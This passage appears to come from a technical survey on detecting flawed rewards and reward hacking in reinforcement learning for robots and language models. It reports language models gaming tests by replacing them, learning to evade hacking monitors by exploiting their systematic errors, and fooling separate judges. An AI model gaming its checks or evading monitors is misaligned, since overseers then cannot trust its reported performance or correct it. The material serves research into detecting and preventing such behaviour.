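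Some errors do no harm, and a few help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simplified form of reinforcement learning for language models. It finds that a wrong score usually does little damage if it is below the policy's current average, unless it belongs to the best answer. A wrong score also does little damage if the policy almost never produces the answer. The trick in the earlier example shows the limit of this result, because the probability that counts as "almost never" in the theorem shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

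One helpful reward error is to score a mediocre answer too low. In the simplest case, the logarithm of an answer's weight grows at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a policy writes a complete solution 1% of the time, half a solution 30% of the time and nothing useful otherwise. With rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the average is 0.16. The growth rate is 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084 for complete solutions and 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.102 for half solutions, so training pushes the policy toward half solutions about twelve times as fast. If half solutions earn nothing, the average is 0.01 and only complete solutions gain weight.

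This counts against using progress rewards to give credit for partial success, which is a common reason for using them. Shang and colleagues also found in experiments that partial credit can slow learning when partly correct answers are much more common than correct ones. But their theory assumes that training takes every possible answer into account, however rare. A real learner that never produces a complete solution gets no signal from the stricter reward, so partial credit may be the only way to start.

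A correct ranking doesn't ensure fast learning either. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training is slow if a reward model gives similar scores to all the answers a policy is likely to produce, even if it ranks them perfectly. The minimum time needed for a given improvement scales with the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so reducing the variance by a factor of a thousand makes this minimum ten times longer. In their experiments, a less accurate proxy with more varied scores sometimes produced better results than the true reward. The variance depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for training one language model can be nearly useless for another.

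## How failures can be detected

Catching a faulty proxy takes the fewest resources before any agent trains on it, because tests then need only recordings and a few simple policies. These tests can't, however, show what ways of earning reward an agent will discover during training. Checks during training can show this, but they take more resources, and the agent may learn to get around them.

Zhang and colleagues sort the benchmarks for robot progress models by what they measure. *Fidelity* is whether the model's score matches actual progress. *Robustness and generalization* is whether the score keeps its meaning across new tasks, cameras, robots and imperfect attempts. *Downstream utility* is whether using the score leads to better policies or better choices of data. Good results on one are weak evidence of good results on the others.

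### Why a clock gets a perfect score

The most common fidelity test has the model score each frame in a video of a successful attempt, then calculates the correlation between the scores and the order of the frames. Time and progress rise together in such a video, so a high correlation doesn't show which of them the model is measuring. For example, a function that ignores the images and returns only the fraction of the video elapsed (t/T) has a correlation of 1.0.

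For their robotics survey, Liang and colleagues built a benchmark that separates the two. It contains 1,117 videos of robots running learned policies, with labels for when each condition of a task came true and when the robot lost it again. They compared 27 evaluators with a clock:

| Evaluator | Correlation with time | Ranking of finished attempts | Detecting falls in progress (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
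| Clock | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.354 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |

Correlation is a poor measure because a clock scores highest on it and is useless for everything else. Plain accuracy is no better. About 90% of the changes in this benchmark were upward, so a program that always answers "rising" would beat the best evaluator, which was right 86.5% of the time.

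Correlation with time can also penalize a correct progress estimate, as Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*. Suppose a robot is 10%, 30% and 50% done, drops what it is holding, and continues from 20% to 40% and 60%. A perfect estimator has a rank correlation with time of 0.71 on this video, while an estimator that only reports elapsed time gets 1.0.

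A test set without mistakes can favor the wrong model, as data from one study show. The study compared two ways of turning the same predictions into a progress score. One took the median of the predicted distribution at each frame, and the other took the peak closest to the previous estimate. On a parcel task, where one of 196 test recordings contained a mistake, the average errors were almost equal, at 1.09 percentage points for the median and 1.10 for the peak. On a bottle task, where 25 of 120 recordings contained mistakes, the median's average error was 6.04 points and the peak's was 3.31. All 3,156 recordings in the dataset end in success, so it still lacks examples of failed attempts.

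### Lazy policies and hidden clocks

Doing nothing, acting at random, and repeating a short loop are policies that need no training and can reveal a flawed reward. If one of them earns about as much as a person doing the task, the reward doesn't measure the task. The idle player in the Atari experiments showed in this way that the rewards were for survival.

Loops, sequences that return to the starting state, matter most for models that compare two observations, because the estimates for an action and its reversal may not cancel. If a model adds 0.30 to a robot's score for lifting a cup and subtracts 0.25 for putting it back, the robot gains 0.50 over ten rounds even though the cup ends up where it started.

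These runs take minutes and need no labels. They catch rewards for staying alive, moving about or going in circles, but miss tricks that take practice, such as blocking a camera at the right moment. They can also raise false alarms, because doing nothing is sometimes correct, as when a robot is waiting for a kettle to boil.

Clocks keep rising while nobody acts, so an idle recording also reveals them. The designer can then remove them and see whether the model's predictions fail, as the NetHack researchers did with the turn count. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 35 robot tasks, removed written timestamps from the videos given to one model. Another model, GVL, scores frames in shuffled order, so it can't infer progress from a frame's position.

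Covering up a clock is easy, but the blank patch may disrupt the behavior of a model that has never seen one. Retraining without the clock avoids this problem but requires another training run. Neither method helps if the clock is something nobody has noticed, such as a moving shadow or a growing pile of used parts.

### Backward clips and wrong instructions

Reversed clips, which some robot models train on, also provide an easy test of whether a score follows progress or elapsed time. Liu and colleagues play a clip of a successful attempt forward and then backward without a break. They average the score's correlation with rising progress in the forward half and its correlation with falling progress in the backward half. A score that tracks only elapsed time gets 1 in the forward half and −1 in the backward half, so its average is 0.

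They also keep the video and change the instruction. The score should rise most under the instruction that the robot actually carried out. In the easier version, the wrong instructions come from other tasks. In the harder one, each wrong instruction changes a single detail: the object, the action, the placement or a constraint. A model passes on a video only if the correct instruction beats every wrong one. All figures in the table are multiplied by 100:

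| Model | Forward only | Forward, then backward | Instructions from other tasks | One detail changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward-32B | 94 | 25 | 56 | 26 |
| Robometer | 86 | 89 | 82 | 29 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 (8B) | 93 | 94 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99 | 96 | 70 | 47 |
| Flora | 94 | 83 | 82 | 70 |

All five models score well in the first column. If TOPReward scored 94 on the forward half of the second test, as it did in the first test, then it scored about −43 on the backward half, so its estimates mostly kept rising while the robot undid its work. Robo-Dopamine handled reversal very well but hardly responded to the instruction. Unlike the other models in the table, it was given a demonstration of each task, and it probably took the goal from that.

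Playing a video backward can't show whether a model that scores each picture separately bases its scores on anything relevant, because each picture gets the same score in both directions. LIV, which compares single pictures with text, got 8.33 both times. A visible clock also runs backward with the video, so a model that bases its scores on the clock will pass the test.

### Failed and stalled attempts

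Real failures take more work to collect, because people have to record them and label when things went wrong. They also reveal errors that edited videos don't. Liang and colleagues grouped the real failures they collected into four types: motions that don't have their intended effect, wrong objects or destinations, conditions that are achieved and then lost, and camera views that miss the decisive event.

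Three of the models, including TOPReward and VLAC-Cut, each gave final scores typical of completed attempts to at least half of the failed attempts in the first two groups. General-purpose models detected dropped objects much more reliably than misplaced ones, which look like progress unless they are checked against the instruction. When no camera showed the task, most models that compared pairs of images still reported progress, and none of the 27 evaluators had an output option for "cannot tell".

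Detecting more failures usually meant more false alarms. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared two images at a time, it found 36% of the drops in task progress, but about two thirds of the drops it reported were wrong. When it was given the whole video, it found only 24%, and about a quarter of its reports were wrong. The median specialized model reported a drop in a quarter of the cases where the task was advancing.

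Stalls need their own examples because nothing visibly breaks. Robometer, by Liang and colleagues, includes robots that stopped, moved back and forth, or competently did a task other than the one they were given. A good progress score should level off or stay low in these cases.

Recovery is even harder to detect. Liu and colleagues recorded matched attempts in which a robot made the same kind of error and then ignored it, fixed it, or tried to fix it and failed. A model passed an attempt only if its score moved in the right direction at every stage. The best model passed 39% of attempts, compared with 17% expected from guessing each direction at random. Several models raised their scores while the robot was trying to fix the error but didn't lower them when the fix failed.

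### Comparing rewards without training a policy

If a trusted reward exists, for example in a simulator, a designer can compare the proxy with it directly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a method for this called EPIC. It first converts each reward to a standard form that removes potential-based shaping. Leaving out actions, this is

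C(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + E[γR(s′, S′) − R(s, S′) − γR(S, S′)],

where S and S′ are states drawn at random. For a shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the terms cancel and C is zero everywhere. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), so it is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

The corridor shows a danger in applying this to progress rewards. The plain difference reward can be written as

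P(s′) − P(s) = [γP(s′) − P(s)] + (1 − γ)P(s′).

EPIC removes the part in brackets, which leaves 0.01 times the level reward when γ = 0.99. The factor of 0.01 does not affect the correlation, so the distance between the two rewards is 0, although one made the agent finish and the other made it wait in cell nine. EPIC does not detect this difference because the corridor breaks the shaping theorem's condition on the final state.

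EPIC may pair states that could never follow one another. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe et al., 2022) addresses this by using a model of the environment to evaluate rewards on transitions close to the training data. *STARC* (Skalse et al., 2023) defines distances between rewards that bound how much a policy can lose when it optimizes one and is judged by the other. All these methods take much less computation than training a policy, but they need a reward to compare the proxy with, and people usually mine a proxy because they don't have one.

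### Training an adversary to find exploits

A designer can also search for exploits on purpose before the main training run. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, do this for language models with a reward model that stays fixed:

1. A *hacker*, itself a language model, learns to write answers that score highly.
2. An *auditor* reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuinely good.
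3. The hacker loses reward when the auditor suspects it, so it looks for exploits that the auditor misses. The auditor then trains on those.
4. In the main run, the auditor no longer changes, and the policy receives R · A^k instead of R, where k sets how severe the reduction is.

With k = 1, an answer that scores 10 but has only a 10% chance of being genuine earns 1. The table shows results for one model, Llama-3.1-8B, on programming problems where it could game the tests instead of solving the problem:

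| Training | Answers that gamed the tests | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reward | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Average of several reward models | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The auditor helped more than averaging reward models, but gaming was still almost five times as common as before training. The method requires an extra round of adversarial training, and the auditor can learn only about the kinds of exploit that the hacker finds.

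A short search can miss failures that develop slowly. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automated checkers, describes an experiment with eight biases planted in model judges. The models in training took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit six of the biases and never exploited the other two.

### True checks during training

Once training starts, the simplest safeguard is to measure true success periodically and look for the point where it stops rising with the proxy. The robot researchers did this by plotting perceived success against true success.

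The number of human checks required depends on how small a change one wants to detect. Suppose the true success rate falls from 60% to 50% between two checkpoints. With 100 human checks at each, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so the fall could easily be chance. With 400 checks at each, it is about 3.5 points, and the fall is unlikely to be chance. Detecting rare but serious failures takes many more checks.

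In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to answer medical and science questions. Another model checked each answer against a *rubric*, a list of criteria for that question, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the answer met. With a weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, the medical model's score on an outside benchmark peaked at training step 200. By step 450, it had lost a quarter of its gain, but the training reward was still rising. Someone choosing a version by reward alone would therefore have kept a later, worse one.

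### Checkers the policy never saw

People are too slow to judge every checkpoint thoroughly, so Wan and colleagues propose a panel of automatic checkers for robots. At each checkpoint, the designer runs the attempts that passed the training checker through checkers not used in training, and reports the fraction they reject. A policy that has learned the task should pass both kinds of checker.

Another suggested check is to score the first and last checkpoints with both the training checker and the panel, then divide the panel's gain by the training checker's gain. If the training score rises from 0.30 to 0.80 and the panel's score from 0.30 to 0.45, the ratio is 0.15/0.50 = 0.3, so 30% of the improvement shows up in the panel's score. If the training score rose, a negative ratio means the panel scored the last checkpoint lower than the first. The ratio is unreliable when the training score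 has barely changed.

According to Wan and colleagues, nobody has yet run this protocol on robots. They call the question of how far a policy can push a learned checker before the checker's score stops tracking the task "largely undeveloped" in robotics. The error rates they collected from the field all come from behavior that no one had optimized against the checker, so they probably understate the errors a policy would encounter or create in training.

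Mahmoud and colleagues used such a panel for language models. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria the training checker had newly credited and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak checker, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger checker, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The true rates may be higher, because a single approving vote was enough to clear a criterion.

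The panel needs three calls to expensive models for every criterion of every test question, at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal in the policy itself. The policy writes answers given the rubric, and they measure how much less likely it is to write the same answers without it. This gap had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores, and the best checkpoint by this measure was within 100 training steps of the best by the panel's scores.

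Judges who share a rubric can agree and still miss what the rubric leaves out. All three judges used the same rubric and preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. *Checking the Checkers* reports that judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of questions in one comparison. The trained model's answers covered more of the rubric's points but were less accurate and less concise.

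Evaluating without the rubric gives more independent evidence. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), two judges from different model families, neither using the rubric, confirmed the gains from training. But *Checking the Checkers* describes a policy trained against one judge that also fooled the separate "gold" judge meant to catch it.

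The evaluators on a robot panel could easily share a bias toward elapsed time. In the benchmark from Liang and colleagues, nearly two thirds of the evaluators tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task on most attempts that had setbacks or ended unfinished.

### When the detector becomes part of the reward

A designer who can detect hacking will be tempted to penalize it, but the penalty can train the policy either to stop hacking or to evade detection.

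In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model on tasks with known loopholes, such as a programming task where it could replace the tests meant to grade it. They penalized answers flagged by a monitor, which was either a second language model or a probe of the trained model's activations. They set the monitor's threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate on validation data. Most runs still ended in hacking, because the model learned to exploit systematic errors in the monitors.

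Accuracy before training was a poor guide to which monitors would work. Simulated monitors that gave the wrong verdict at random 10% or 30% of the time did as well as, or better than, real monitors that were at least as accurate, because random errors have no pattern to learn. Even when the simulated monitor was wrong 10% of the time, hacking earned an average of 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt.

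Stronger or more frequent penalties reduced hacking more but also led to more evasion. Careful designs did better in two other tasks, and some brought hacking back to its level before training.

A monitor's alarms are more likely to be false when hacking is rare, which is when early detection would be most useful. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest answers. If 20 of 1,000 answers are hacks, it flags 16 of them and 49 honest answers, so about three quarters of its alarms are false. If 500 are hacks, it flags 400 of them and 25 honest answers, so about 6% of its alarms are false.

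Designers can keep one detector out of the reward so that the policy has no direct incentive to defeat it. *Checking the Checkers* mentions an auditing agent that flagged all six hacked runs in an experiment. That result doesn't show how often the agent flags clean runs, which a designer would also need to know.

### Comparing a finished policy with a trusted one

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) treats detection as a search for anomalies. A detector compares how a trusted policy and an unknown one choose actions, and raises an alarm if the difference is large. It doesn't need the true reward. None of the detectors tested in the paper worked well on every task.

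A detector that checks single actions may miss small differences that can add up to great harm, as with the insulin doses. A policy much better than the trusted one also looks anomalous. The method therefore works best for deciding which policies a person should examine.

### An audit of the frame counter

The frame counter from the Nintendo games is a simple proxy to run these tests on. Suppose it uses two bytes of memory and rises by one every frame, or 3,600 times a minute. Nobody has run the tests on it, but the results follow from how the counter works.

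| Test | Result | Exposes the counter? |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with time on successful play | 1.0 | No |
| Do nothing, act at random or loop for a minute | 3,600 each time, the same as skilled play | Yes |
| Remove everything that rises while nobody acts | No objective is left | Yes |
| Play the recorded memory backward | The counter falls, as progress should | No |
| Change the goal | The score stays the same | Yes |
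| Add failed attempts | A 60-second failure beats a 50-second success | Yes |
| Compare its difference reward with a trusted reward | It is 1 at every step, so no correlation exists | Yes |

Doing nothing for a minute is the easiest test, and it is enough to reject this proxy. The last row reflects a problem that *UR-VC* (2026) describes for time-based robot labels. Over H steps of a recording with T steps, the label always rises by H/T, so useful and useless actions get the same credit.

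If the designer trained an agent anyway, the outcome would depend on when the game stops. In runs of fixed length, the counter always reaches the same total, so there is no gain to check. If death ends the run, the agent may learn to stand somewhere safe. Suppose the average run grows from 1,000 to 3,600 frames while Mario still gets only a fifth of the way through the level. The proxy has risen by 2,600 with no change in the true measure, so the ratio of true gain to proxy gain is 0. Comparing the counter with other clocks would not reveal the failure, because they would show the same gain.

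An adversary would discover almost immediately that standing still raises the counter, and a comparison with the recorded player would show that this behavior is unusual. But if the designer then penalized standing still, the agent could step left and right instead, and the counter would rise just as fast.

Real objectives are harder to audit because they mix counters with useful numbers. Suppose a minute of skilled play raises a mixed objective by 100 points and a minute of idling raises it by 60. Skilled play still scores higher, so the designer might accept the objective without noticing that most of the gain would accrue without playing. Subtracting the idle gain leaves 40 points for skilled play. Those points would still include any counter that advances only while Mario is walking, and detecting it would require a random or looping run.
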